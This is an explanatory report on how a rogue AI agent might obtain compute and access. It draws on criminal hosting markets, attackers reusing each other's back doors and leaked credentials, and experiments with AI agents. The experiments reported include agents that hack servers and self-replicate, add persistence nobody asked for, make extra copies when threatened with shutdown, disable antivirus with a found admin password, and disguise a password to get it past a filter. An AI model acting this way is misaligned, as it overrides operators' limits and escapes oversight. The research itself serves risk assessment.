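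Supply did not limit sales. Merchants listed 14,931 packages that allowed abuse, and customers bought only about a fifth of them. A merchant ordered the server from a legitimate company only after the customer had paid, so the unsold packages were not idle machines, and supply could easily have grown if more customers had come. A server rented to one customer was unavailable to others, but a merchant could get another from any of hundreds of companies.

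MaxiDed made little money. It took in $3.4 million over seven years and kept about $280,000 before paying for staff, offices and equipment, and it lost money in 2017 and 2018. Its operators also ran a far more profitable file-sharing business on servers from their own marketplace, and left about $399,000 of its bills unpaid. Noroozian and colleagues speculate that the operators valued MaxiDed mainly as a source of cheap servers.

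These accounts also show roughly how much one customer helps another by keeping the supplier in business. Revenue averaged about $230 per server order, so at a 20% commission an extra order would have earned MaxiDed about $46. Covering the 2017 loss of $306,000 would have taken more than 6,600 extra orders, and the company had received fewer than 15,000 in its whole existence. A handful of rogue agents renting servers would therefore have done almost nothing for the other customers, but several thousand might have kept the business going without knowing about one another.

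### Why cheats don't ruin every market

Criminals can't sue one another, so it is surprising that they trade with strangers at all. Herley and Florêncio, in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), argue that in one kind of market they mostly shouldn't trade with strangers. They looked at chat channels where people advertised stolen card numbers and passwords. Every description of these channels mentions "rippers", who take the money and deliver nothing. The prices also made little sense. One advertised batch of 40,000 financial accounts had a face value of $10 million but a price of less than $500. If the accounts were worth that much, somebody would have paid more.

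Their explanation comes from the economist George Akerlof's work on used cars, in which sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't. Suppose an item's quality *q* is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The seller will accept any price above *q*, and a buyer who knew the quality would pay up to 1.5*q*. If both knew *q*, every item could sell at a price acceptable to both.

Now suppose that only the seller knows. At a price *p*, owners of items better than *p* keep them, so the quality on offer runs from 0 to *p* and averages *p*/2. A buyer will then pay at most

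1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p

The buyer would pay less than the asking price. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the best remaining sellers leave and the average quality falls again. At an asking price of 0.8 the buyer would pay only 0.6, and at 0.6 only 0.45. In the end nothing sells, even though every item is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

In practice, the chat channels stayed open. Herley and Florêncio describe the risk of meeting a ripper as a tax on every transaction, which criminals can avoid by dealing repeatedly with partners who have delivered before. They conclude that serious business happens inside gangs and alliances, leaving the open channels to newcomers and the people who cheat them. A rogue agent with no contacts would start as a newcomer and face the same risk of being cheated.

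Market operators have found ways to reduce the problem. With escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. Reputation systems show past dealings, so a seller with a good name has something to lose. According to Thomas and colleagues, trusted reviewers test new products for other members, and some communities vet applicants by interviewing them and asking for references from other criminals or evidence of past crimes. But police officers have joined criminal rings by posing as vetted members, and have sometimes taken over whole forums.

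None of these methods works equally well for everything on sale. Escrow can protect a buyer from a seller who never delivers, but a stolen password that works on delivery may still be worth little because the seller has sold it to five other people. Herley and Florêncio point out that nothing stops a seller from doing this. Buying software is also risky. Researchers have found phishing kits (ready-made fake websites for stealing passwords) that secretly sent whatever they collected to the kits' creators.

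Hosting is much easier to judge, because a customer can see within minutes whether a server works. A bad server costs at most the rent already paid. MaxiDed's customers kept buying even though they paid in advance, had no reputation scores to consult, and got no refund if a legitimate company shut their server down. They also limited their risk by renting for shorter periods when they planned something more likely to draw complaints. The median rental was 31 days for the riskiest uses, compared with about 90 for servers that allowed no abuse. When companies shut down servers rented for the riskiest uses early, the customer lost a median of only six days.

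Pay-per-install services also avoided having to trust affiliates by paying only after their own software had connected to them from the infected machine. The lemons argument therefore applies much more to an agent trying to buy secrets from strangers than to one trying to rent a server.

### The dull work behind the services

Shared criminal infrastructure needs people to maintain it. *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (Collier, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) draws on eleven interviews with people who ran or maintained "booter" services, which knock websites and gamers offline for a fee, and on searches of an archive of 25 criminal forums and chat channels with over 70 million posts. The interviewees spent most of their time on tedious chores such as renting and configuring servers, answering customers, chasing payments and moving elsewhere after a hosting company threw them out. One said setting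 up a booter was easy, but "providing the power to run it is the tricky part".

Forum moderators read through large numbers of posts and complaints, often for nothing or for about $20 a month. Good server managers were scarce, and a booter could quickly lose its reputation when one left. *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, the research team's summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that people are far more likely to leave this work because of burnout than because of the police.

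MaxiDed's records show similar routine work. They include 26,562 support tickets, or about ten a day. In one, a customer complained that a server had stopped responding. The staff gave the server a new address and, after learning what the customer had been running, said to carry on. In another, the staff asked for a $300 "abuse fee" to turn a suspended server back on.

According to Collier and colleagues, this work mostly remained manual because the operators lacked the skill to automate it and because the legitimate services they depended on kept shutting them down. An AI agent might well have the skill, but it would still face shutdowns, since a hosting company that bans customers for abuse will do so whether a person or an AI manages the account.

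### An agent as the customer

One view is that this trade would not work for rogue agents because it depends on human institutions: reputations built over years, moderators who settle disputes, and staff who deal with payment companies. The opposing view is that people would still run these institutions, and a rogue agent could just buy from them. The seller would not need to know that the customer is an AI, and customers would not need to coordinate.

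For renting servers, the records support the second view. MaxiDed's customers didn't need an introduction from another criminal. They signed up on a website, added money to an account balance and chose a package. Some left the location field blank. If something broke, they used a live chat or opened a support ticket, which a present-day agent can write.

Research on pay-per-install services offers a more limited parallel. For six months, Caballero and colleagues ran programs that posed as the services' own software. One service banned a computer during testing, but the researchers changed its internet address and continued. The programs bought nothing, so the study shows only that a criminal service may fail to notice that it is dealing with software other than its own.

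Payment would be harder, though the difficulty may not be getting a market to accept an agent's money. MaxiDed accepted 23 payment methods over its lifetime. It began having trouble using PayPal in 2015 and dropped it in early 2018. Bitcoin brought in $1.3 million, nearly as much as the online payment service WebMoney, and MaxiDed added eight more cryptocurrencies around the end of 2017. An agent with a funded cryptocurrency wallet could have paid MaxiDed in the same way as a person. Noroozian and colleagues also cite research on a service that sold attacks on websites. The service became less profitable when it lost its regulated payment channel, but it survived on cryptocurrency.

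The payment systems that companies have built for agents, such as Mastercard's Agent Pay, seem less suited to this, because a criminal host would prefer not to appear in their records. None of the 2026 cases described so far includes a rogue agent paying a criminal seller, so the argument that agents could be customers is based on how these markets treat customers in general.

How much a purchase would help depends on what the agent lacks. Booters and pay-per-install services let people with no technical skill do things they otherwise could not. An agent that can already break into computers would gain less from buying that skill, but it would still need somewhere to run. A $35 virtual server from MaxiDed could probably hold an OpenClaw agent whose model runs elsewhere, but not a frontier model.

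Sellers might also turn such customers away if they recognised them. Criminal services enforce rules, partly out of conviction and partly to avoid attention. Collier and colleagues quote a drug market's administrator who had banned three sellers in one evening for offering fentanyl, and mention a booter whose owner forbade attacks on schools. A host that learned it had rented a server to an escaped AI might reasonably decide that the rent was not worth the extra police attention. However, a rule against AI customers would be hard to enforce in a business that asks customers so little about themselves.

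### An agent as the seller

Selling is harder for an agent, though how much harder depends on the job. A forum seller needs a name that buyers trust, and an agent that can't stay online for months would struggle to build one. An agent might pass an online interview, as undercover police have, but police have colleagues who can help them maintain a false identity.

MaxiDed's merchants had an easier job because customers never saw them, so they needed no public reputation. They mostly copied offers from legitimate hosting companies' websites, listed them at a higher price, ordered the server after a sale and answered tickets. Some had automated the copying. Of the selling jobs in these studies, this one looks the most suitable for an AI agent.

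Even there, getting paid could be a problem. MaxiDed took bitcoin from customers but paid merchants only through accounts at WebMoney and another payment company, Epayments. Merchants also needed accounts with the legitimate companies whose servers they resold. An agent in their place would have had to open and keep both kinds of account, whereas a customer needed only an account with MaxiDed. Most merchants also earned little. Three of the 14 received nothing, and two of the others took most of the money. A rogue agent, however, could get by on less income than a person.

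Running the whole marketplace would be harder still, since the owner has to hold customers' money, pay suppliers and rebuild after every ban. Agents don't burn out, which would be an advantage in work that people quit from boredom, but the work goes on for months and agents still struggle with long-term planning. In the nearer term, human owners may use agents to answer support tickets and repair servers. Those agents would not be rogue, but they could make it cheaper for human criminals to run services that rogue agents might rent.

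Police action affects buyers and sellers differently. When the authorities closed MaxiDed, its customers all lost their supplier at once. Noroozian and colleagues think its merchants could have moved to another marketplace, losing little more than unpaid bills. The effects can also spread through suppliers that buy from each other. One booter operator told Collier and colleagues that 70% of his attack power came from other sites. Agents renting from several apparently separate services could therefore depend on a single supplier and lose their servers on the same day.

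## Records of attackers using what others left behind

Attackers have used other attackers' break-ins to get into computers since at least 2001. The evidence comes from malware code, server logs and traps that researchers set. There are no order books or support tickets like the ones police seized from MaxiDed, because no money changes hands.

### A worm that used another worm's back door

On 4 August 2001 somebody released Code Red II, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) that infected web servers running Microsoft's IIS software. It installed a back door, or hidden way in, on each server. The audit office of the US Congress warned that any later attacker could use this back door to run commands on the server (GAO, 2001).

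About six weeks later, a worm called Nimda began looking for these back doors and for similar ones left by an older worm, sadmind/IIS. CERT/CC (2001), a security response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, published a sample of 16 requests that Nimda sent to web servers. Four tried Code Red II's back door, and the other 12 tried to exploit flaws in IIS itself.

Code Red II's author evidently wanted a back door, but had no obvious reason to want Nimda to use it. On a security mailing list that summer, Denis Normand suggested that sadmind/IIS had left its back door by accident and that Code Red II's author had made leaving one a core purpose. FitzGerald (2001) replied, disputing part of this and calling the step that created the back door "entirely unnecessary".

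It is harder to say how much Nimda gained. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) reports that it spread in at least five ways, including by email and through infected web pages, but gives no figure for infections through the back doors. Over several months, the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory logged attacks from 125,000 machines infected with Code Red II and 63,000 infected with Nimda. Including the earlier Code Red I, 20,000 machines had carried two of the three worms and 1,000 all three. But worms that attack the same unpatched software will often infect the same machines, even if none of them helps another.

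The model that Staniford and colleagues fitted to Code Red I shows what one would need to know. Let *x* be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and *K* the number of new victims each infected machine finds per hour at the start. Then

dx/dt = Kx(1 − x)

*K* is larger when more machines are vulnerable. Staniford and colleagues estimated *K* at 1.8 when Code Red I spread on 19 July 2001, and at 0.7 when the worm started again on 1 August. They inferred that owners had repaired slightly more than half of the vulnerable machines in between. Early in an outbreak, infections would double about every 23 minutes with a *K* of 1.8 and about every hour with a *K* of 0.7.

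Now suppose Nimda could enter *V* servers through flaws in IIS, and another *B* servers only through a back door. The back doors would then multiply *K* for Nimda's attacks on servers by

(V + B)/V

A back door didn't help Nimda on a server it could have entered anyway. *B* was probably above zero, because patching IIS after Code Red II had got in would not have removed the back door. But nobody seems to have measured *B*, so we can tell from the records that Nimda used another worm's back doors, but not how much they helped.

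### Free hacking tools that report to someone else

People who break into a web server often upload a web shell, a script that lets them control the server from a browser. Many use shells that others have posted on hacking sites. *No Honor Among Thieves* (Starov, Dahse and colleagues, 2016) collected 1,449 web shells and found that a good number also gave access to someone other than the intruder.

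Of the 481 distinct shells whose code was checked, 250 required a login, and 77 of those logins could be bypassed. Other shells revealed their own location when somebody opened them. In a test of 541 shells, 29% contacted outside websites through the user's browser, though some did so for harmless reasons, such as loading a font from Google.

To find out whether anyone acted on this information, Starov and colleagues briefly placed each shell on their own server three times a day for eight weeks. They never published the web addresses, so visitors could have learned them only from the shells. They received 690 requests from 71 internet addresses in 17 countries, for only 30 of the 541 shells. The server returned a "page not found" error to every visitor, so these were attempts to get in, and nobody took anything over.

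An intruder who installs a free web shell containing a hidden login bypass unintentionally shares the server with whoever tampered with the shell. Starov and colleagues believe that people planted these bypasses deliberately, although later authors may have copied some of them unknowingly. The intruder doesn't have to write a tool, and the person who tampered with the shell gets access to a server without having to break in, but can't choose which one.

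People with no connection to the tool can also find shells, because search engines index unprotected ones. A web designer who set up three fake shell pages drew tens of attackers a day over six months. Starov and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which Canali and Balzarotti put 17 working shells online as bait. Attackers who found them used them to upload their own shells, then switched to those. They presumably thought another intruder had left the bait shells, and were willing to use them.

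Intruders try to prevent this. Besides the logins, 61 of the 481 shells pretended not to exist when Google's indexing software visited.

### Back doors that outlive their owners

A tampered shell keeps reporting to the same web domain even after the domain's owner lets the registration expire. Anyone can then register the domain and receive the reports. Starov and colleagues registered eight such domains and, over three months, received requests tied to 311 hacked hosts.

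The security company watchTowr repeated the exercise in 2025 on a larger scale. *Backdooring Your Backdoors* describes how the company's researchers bought more than 40 lapsed domains for about $20 each. Over 4,000 live back doors connected to those domains, including some on government systems in Bangladesh, China and Nigeria. One kind of shell also sent the password that the intruder had set to keep other people out.

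Leftovers of this kind can last a long time. In 2015, shells contacted alturks.com more often than any other domain. At the time, the domain belonged to a company that fills unused domains with advertisements. It was one of the domains watchTowr bought almost a decade later.

Both teams only logged the requests and sent nothing back that would have given them control, so their results show that anyone with $20 could have taken over thousands of footholds, but not that criminals did. A criminal who took one over could use the server alongside the original intruder or lock the intruder out. Intruders might also lose control of their own computers, since some requests came from people trying out shells on their own machines. Starov and colleagues point out that whoever controlled the domain could have broken into those machines.

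### Stolen credentials in public view

In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, a public library of reusable JavaScript packages. It searched infected computers for credentials and published what it found in a new repository under the victim's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, the worm then used stolen npm credentials to infect other packages that the victim maintained.

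A second version followed on 24 November. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counted 796 infected packages, which together had more than 20 million downloads a week.

The worm's own code contains the one proven form of reuse. A copy that found no GitHub credential on its computer searched GitHub for repositories that earlier copies had created, took the first stolen credential that still worked, and used it to publish the new victim's data. If it found neither a working GitHub credential nor an npm one, it tried to delete the user's files, so a credential stolen from an earlier victim could keep a later copy from attempting the deletion.

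The copies sent one another no messages, but each published data that the others could find and use. This wasn't help between unrelated actors, because the same author had given every repository a fixed description and programmed every copy to search for it. The process also did little to sustain itself. A copy borrowed a GitHub credential only if it had found none on its own machine, so the data it published would seldom have included a new one for the next copy to borrow.

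Anyone else could have used the published credentials. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025) examined more than 30,000 repositories and found up to 400,000 distinct strings that looked like secrets. Only about 2.5% had been verified as working, and more than half of those were short-lived login tokens. But over 60% of the leaked npm credentials were still valid about a week after the outbreak began. GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked credentials, counted over 33,000 secrets in a snapshot of 20,649 repositories from the first day. Neither count establishes that a third party used any of these secrets.

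A theft from users of Trust Wallet, a cryptocurrency wallet, comes closer. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the company lost control of its browser extension, that the thief took about $8.5 million, and that the company thought the Shai-Hulud 2.0 worm was likely responsible. The worm had exposed credentials that led to a key for publishing the extension, which let the thief skip the company's usual approval process. The thief may have been the worm's operator, using credentials they had stolen themselves. But if the thief was someone else who found the credentials in public, the worm had already done most of the break-in for them.

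### What intruders share and what they fight over

Published credentials are easy to share, and Shai-Hulud's operator had no way of keeping other people from copying them.

Two intruders can also use the same hacked server, but they often try not to. Lecture slides from ICIR (2005), an internet research centre, note that the worm Code Red II killed Code Red I on the machines it infected, but its back door later let in another worm, Nimda. Staniford and colleagues say that competition from Code Red II held back Code Red I's return in August 2001. Code Red II's author had programmed it to stop on 1 October, and Code Red I returned every month after that.

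Mirai, which built a botnet out of cameras and routers in 2016, killed rival malware and closed services that other malware could have used to get in. Malware that mines cryptocurrency on other people's computers has a reason to do the same, since processor time used by one program is unavailable to another.

SentinelLABS's *PCPJack* (2026) describes a worm that spreads across exposed cloud services, steals credentials and removes the tools of TeamPCP, a hacking group that claimed several high-profile intrusions early in 2026. The worm has been active since late April and replaces TeamPCP's tools with its own, according to SecurityWeek's *‘PCPJack’ Worm Removes TeamPCP Infections, Steals Credentials*.

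PCPJack steals credentials, which one intruder can take without depriving another, so a shortage of processor time doesn't explain why it evicts other intruders. A plausible reason is the risk that a second intruder will alert the owner. Clients of pay-per-install services ran the same risk, but unlike them, an intruder who controls the machine directly can remove the others.

It is also unclear whether TeamPCP's break-ins made PCPJack's easier. PCPJack looks for services that their owners have left exposed, and if TeamPCP got in the same way, those exposed services explain both sets of break-ins.

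An intruder that removes its rivals can become the only one able to use a foothold that several could have used. If it got in through a back door left by another attacker and then closed it, that back door has helped only one other attacker.

### What case records cannot show

The cases differ in how far the evidence goes.

| What was left | Did anyone else try to use it? | Did an unrelated attacker succeed? |
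|---|---|---|
| Code Red II's back doors | Yes, Nimda did so automatically | Very probably, but no count exists |
| Web shells that revealed their location | Yes, 690 times in eight weeks | No, because the test allowed no access |
| Web shells that researchers left as bait | Yes | Yes, although no real intruder had left them |
| Back doors reporting to lapsed domains | Researchers registered the domains and logged requests | Not shown |
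| Credentials that Shai-Hulud published | Yes, later copies of the worm | Possibly, in the Trust Wallet theft |

Reuse is much more likely to be recorded when it succeeds and is noisy. Nimda's attacks on the Berkeley laboratory were easy to notice because they rose from almost nothing to nearly 100 connection attempts a second in half an hour. A person who quietly used one of the same back doors would have left little to study. Most failures also go unrecorded, since somebody who tries an old password, finds that it no longer works and moves on won't appear in any report on reuse. The missing quiet successes make reuse look rarer than it is, and the missing failures make leftovers look too dependable, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often attackers try reuse or how often it works.

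The records also seldom establish that two actors were unrelated. PCPJack could be the work of a rival or of a former TeamPCP member. In Infosecurity Magazine's *PCPJack Campaign Boots TeamPCP Off Compromised Machines* (2026), Alex Delamotte of the security firm SentinelOne notes that PCPJack's targets resemble those of TeamPCP's campaigns in December 2025, before the group's membership reportedly changed. A former member would know where to look and which tools to remove without needing anything TeamPCP had left behind. Likewise, the records don't prove that different people wrote Code Red II and Nimda.

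Investigators can also see a link between attacks where none exists. Code Red II got its name from a comment in its code, but it shared no code base with Code Red I. Most of the back doors that reported to watchTowr came from a tool resembling one that Lazarus, a North Korean group, had used in 2020. Judging by the targets, watchTowr thought other attackers had probably picked the tool up. If so, the tool was itself a leftover, and an investigator who identified attackers by their tools would have blamed the wrong group.

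### What a program could do alone

None of this requires much intelligence. Nimda could not learn or plan, and it used another worm's back doors because Nimda's author had listed where to look. Shai-Hulud tested whether a stolen credential worked before using it, but it also followed fixed instructions. Starov and colleagues watched two programs post the addresses of vulnerable websites in a chat channel. About six seconds after one of them posted an address, a new bot running on that website joined another channel on the same server. One group probably ran all of these programs, but no person had to act during the handover.

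People had come up with these methods beforehand. Somebody had to notice that Code Red II left the same back door on every server it infected and decide that it was worth looking for. watchTowr's researchers had the idea of registering lapsed domains, then used software to extract the domains from a large collection of shells and register them in bulk.

Attackers needed more judgement when what others left behind was varied. Whoever robbed Trust Wallet's users had to understand what an exposed key allowed, alter the extension and register a web domain with a name like the company's. Much of what Shai-Hulud published is similarly varied, with hundreds of thousands of strings that give access to different things or to nothing at all. Ordinary malware can use only the kinds of string its author foresaw, but an AI agent that can read an unfamiliar file and work out what a key is for could use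 some of the others.

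## Experiments with agents that buy, steal or find resources

Researchers have tested whether AI agents can rent computers, break into them, and use secrets that people left in files. The tests used different models and different measures of success, so the results can't show whether buying is easier than stealing. But they do show which steps agents find hard, and therefore which resources left behind by other agents would be useful.

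### Renting a computer

RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute introduced in 2025, tests the separate skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. Its 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights, installing them on new machines and staying there. The agent has to pass financial services' identity checks in one task and buy compute from a cloud provider in another.

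*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a paper by the group Palisade Research, summarises an early result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups, by a measure that counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. This measure is generous. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in ten is

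1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

This reaches 50% when *p* is about 0.067, so a model could reach that mark on a task it fails 14 times out of 15. An agent that is installing software loses little by trying again, but it may not be able to retry an identity check, because a company that has rejected a customer can block further applications.

The Institute later tracked 11 of the tasks over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The top five models were better at obtaining compute and money than at installing themselves on that compute and staying there.

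All of these tasks, including the identity check and the purchase, were simplified, so a pass does not show that a real bank would have accepted the agent. The Institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row undetected. A model with a 60% chance of completing each of four independent steps would have only a 13% chance of completing all four (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that a perfect score would not necessarily mean a model could replicate itself, or that it would try to without being asked.

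Identity checks matter less to an agent that rents from a criminal host such as MaxiDed, where it would mainly need money. It would need more if it ran its own model, because that takes a powerful graphics processor (GPU). Palisade puts the rent for a suitable GPU at $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $720 to $1,440 for 30 days, which is several times what MaxiDed's customers typically paid for a dedicated machine.

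Agents that buy their compute would also leave little behind for other agents to use. When a customer stops paying, the supplier normally takes the server back, whereas a hidden account on a hacked server stays until someone removes it.

The Institute's published scores only cover models up to summer 2025, so they may understate what agents can now do. In Palisade's hacking tests, success rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% with Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later.

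### Breaking in and setting up a copy

Palisade tested agents on the full process of stealing resources. An agent had to break into a server through a flawed website, find login details there, and set up a language model that answered requests. The open-weight Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of a Qwen model.

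The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task. Its last column is calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Runs | Gained full control of the server | Set up a working copy | Working copies as a share of runs that gained control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 (64%) | 9 (19%) | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 9 (36%) | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 25 (81%) | 4 (13%) | 16% |
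| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 (58%) | 16 (33%) | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 (100%) | 2 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 (100%) | 6 (16%) | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 (97%) | 29 (81%) | 83% |

GPT-5.4 set up a working copy in 12 of the 36 runs in which it did not refuse (33%), while the older GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never did so in 132 runs. Some models refused often. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, and counting those as failures lowers its success rate to 15%.

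These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a leftover login would help an agent. If the agent found a login from an earlier intruder that gave full control of the server, it could skip the break-in, and its chance of success would be close to the figure in the last column. Qwen3.6-27B's chance would rise from 33% to 57%. The chances for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 would not change, because they always got in anyway and then failed at the installation. The estimate for Qwen is probably too high, since the runs that got in may have been going better from the start.

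An older test mentioned in the same paper had a similar success rate. In 2025, Pan and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model direct access to the target machine, and it replicated in 70% of attempts.

A password helps an agent that has trouble breaking in, but an agent that has trouble with installation would gain more from a machine where somebody had already set up a model. Leftover weights alone would help it little, at least if the model is public. In some runs, agents chose to download the Qwen weights from Hugging Face, a public library of models that serves as a common source, rather than copy them from the first machine.

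Palisade also tested whether a copy could make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which Palisade stopped the experiment. It broke into each through a different flaw, and no person intervened. In repeated tests with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, the attack started from a saved copy of a machine that an earlier agent had set up. Excluding refusals, 9% of second-stage runs and 6% of third-stage runs produced another working copy.

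The later copies ran on software that an earlier agent had installed for them, and in the demonstration that agent also passed on the original instructions. An unrelated agent that came across the same machine would have to work out for itself what was on it.

Palisade made the targets easy to break into. Each website had one simple flaw and no defences, and it stored login details for the whole server, which real websites rarely do. The server also needed two H100 GPUs for the largest Qwen model or one A100 for the smaller ones. Few servers on the internet have such GPUs, and Palisade thinks finding ones an agent can reach and break into is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. If so, even a list of such servers left behind by one agent could help another. Palisade's agents did not need a list because the prompt named the server to attack.

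### A worm in a simulated company

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, used a more realistic network. It belonged to a fictional company and had 33 virtual machines, including servers, office computers and small devices such as a camera and a printer. A single agent started on an attacker's machine and had seven days to spread. It used an unnamed open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.

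Over 15 runs, the worm gained administrator control of 23.1 machines on average, or 70% of the network, and started copies of itself on 20.4. It spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network. Individual break-ins succeeded 44% of the time. Most failures happened because the model chose a suitable attack but made mistakes in the code. The worm made up for this by trying again. It broke into two of the machines only once each in about 50 attempts.

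This network was also easier to attack than a real one. Guan and colleagues planted at least one weakness on every machine, installed no antivirus or other active defences, and let every machine reach every other. They also wrote tools to handle most of the copying, because the model kept making errors without them.

The main runs did not test whether the worm could run on stolen compute, because its model ran on a pool of GPUs outside the simulated company. Guan and colleagues tested this separately by giving the agent administrator logins for five machines meant to have GPUs. In 22 of 32 attempts (69%), the agent set up its own model there and started a copy of itself that used that model. When the copy relied on a model running elsewhere, 30 of 32 attempts succeeded. This test comes fairly close to measuring what an agent can do with a leftover login, except that the researchers supplied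 the logins, so the agent did not have to find them or check that they still worked.

Guan and colleagues also did not let the worm use keys to commercial AI services or cloud accounts that it could have collected from the machines it entered, because they wanted to show that it could spread without depending on any company. A worm that used such keys would need fewer GPUs of its own.

### Passwords that outlast the agent

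Five of the 33 machines were designed to be entered with a login found elsewhere on the network. Over the 15 runs, the copies took over these machines 58 times out of a possible 75. An intruder on one machine can therefore find what it needs to enter others, which is one condition for a self-sustaining chain of break-ins.

However, the worm's designers had given the copies a shared store of passwords, so the copies did not find these logins independently. Each copy also reserved its target so that no other would attack it at the same time. Because the same designers built this exchange into every copy, the results show how useful a found password is to an agent that receives it, but not how often an unrelated agent would come across it.

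In one run, Guan and colleagues mistakenly packed a file containing the network's management passwords with the worm's code. An agent found the passwords and shared them, and the worm began to spread much faster. At 80 hours the researchers tried to stop every copy by hand, but they missed one. That copy still had the passwords, shared them again, and set off a second wave. Guan and colleagues left this run out of their main results.

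People had exposed those passwords, so they were a common source. But the second wave shows what can happen when someone stops the agents without changing the passwords. If the researchers had stopped the last copy too, the passwords would still have worked for anyone who found them in the files the worm had spread.

Earlier intruders could also hinder later ones. Guan and colleagues report that some attacks failed even though the agent did everything correctly, because the target service had stopped responding properly, probably after a previous attempt damaged it. A second agent might therefore do worse on a network that another agent had already attacked than on a clean one, even if the network's owner had not noticed the first agent.

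### Access that nobody asked for

In two runs, the worm's agents set up lasting access. One agent registered a copy with the machine's service manager, so that the machine would restart it if anyone stopped it. The other created a scheduled task that kept relaunching a copy even after its original process had ended. The instructions did not mention such measures, and the experiment gave no credit for them. Guan and colleagues think the agents inferred them from the general aim of keeping a copy running.

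Two anecdotes can't show how often this happens, and these agents were working for a worm, which is designed to spread. But agents could reason the same way during harmless work, since many ordinary tasks involve keeping something running. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents had to keep an AI service available on a cluster of machines as demand changed. Some made extra copies of themselves without being told to. Limiting resources reduced this in some models, but a threat of shutdown could bring it back even when it was prohibited. An agent that finished such a job without removing the extra copies would leave them running for someone else to find.

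The two additions to the worm's machines would have been of limited direct use to an unrelated agent, because they only restarted the worm's own copy. They could be more useful indirectly, because a restarted copy keeps the machine compromised after somebody thinks they have cleaned it, and any passwords the copy has stored remain on the machine.

The worm also left access by design, installing a small program, known as a beacon, on machines it entered so that it could return. After each run, the researchers connected to these beacons with a separate program to confirm that the worm had gained control. So something other than the worm could use the access it left, although the researchers knew exactly where to look. On some machines the worm instead added its own login keys, which let in only someone who holds the matching private key, so this kind of access can last for years without being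 usable by anyone except the agent that created it.

Some of the agents' changes could help a stranger more. When one agent could not download software over an encrypted connection, it switched the setting to an unencrypted one, without anyone suggesting it, and carried on. The agent was not trying to help anyone else, and it left no password or back door. But if the setting stays in place, an intruder on the same network could more easily tamper with later downloads.

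### Secrets that people leave in files

The agents in these hacking tests did what researchers had told them to do. *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, published in March 2026 by the security company Irregular, instead looked at agents with ordinary office jobs. Irregular set up a fictional firm and gave agents built on commercial models tasks such as looking up documents and storing backups. The agents' standing instructions did not mention hacking.

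In one test, a user asked for information from a restricted document. A lead agent passed the request to a second agent, which reported that it lacked permission to read the document. The lead agent kept insisting. The second agent then examined the source code of the firm's document software, found a secret key its developers had left there, and used it to pass as an administrator.

In another test, an agent saved files to a backup server. A person posing as an employee asked it to download a file that was in fact malware, and the server's antivirus program blocked it. The agent tried to turn the program off but lacked permission. It then searched the scripts in its own tool folder, found an administrator password in one unrelated to downloads, and used it to turn the program off, which allowed the download to go through.

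People had left both secrets, so these agents were using common sources. But the tests suggest that an agent can use a password it wasn't looking for. The backup agent found the password when it hit an obstacle and read whatever files were nearby. It would presumably have used the password even if another agent had put it there.

This was more likely because the lead agent was instructed not to take no for an answer, and the backup agent not to accept errors for any reason. Irregular argues that developers often write such instructions because they improve performance. That is plausible, but these instructions were more forceful than most. Irregular doesn't name the models or give success rates. It reports that the backup agent was likely to stop when the antivirus program blocked the file, and that the full sequence happened in one case. The tests show that agents can behave this way, but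 not how often.

Irregular also mentions a case outside its own tests in which a model collected login tokens from its surroundings, including one it knew belonged to another user.

These agents also left things behind. The published record of the backup test ends with the malware on the server and includes no step that turns the protection back on. The next intruder would have found the machine undefended, even if it didn't know the administrator password.

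In a third test, a malicious user asked two agents to publish a social media post containing a login, and a filter blocked the post. The agents gave up in most runs, but in some they got the password past the filter by disguising it, for example as a report number or a pattern of invisible characters. A password in a public post could in principle help anyone, but the better the agents hid it, the less likely a stranger would be to notice it.

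### A second agent on the same machines

None of these experiments puts an unrelated agent on machines that another agent has already entered. Palisade's later copies and the worm's copies each came from a single family, with the same instructions or a shared store of passwords. Irregular's agents found what people, rather than other agents, had left. A test like the following would give the most direct evidence on whether one agent's leftovers help another.

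Researchers would build a network and make identical copies of it. They would run a first agent on some copies, then bring in a second agent and compare its results across three conditions.

| Network | What the second agent finds | What it adds to the test |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Only the weaknesses and secrets that the researchers planted | The second agent's success without any help |
| Abandoned | The same, plus whatever the first agent left or damaged before it stopped | The effect of leftovers without competition |
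| Occupied | The same, with the first agent still at work | The effect of leftovers and competition together |

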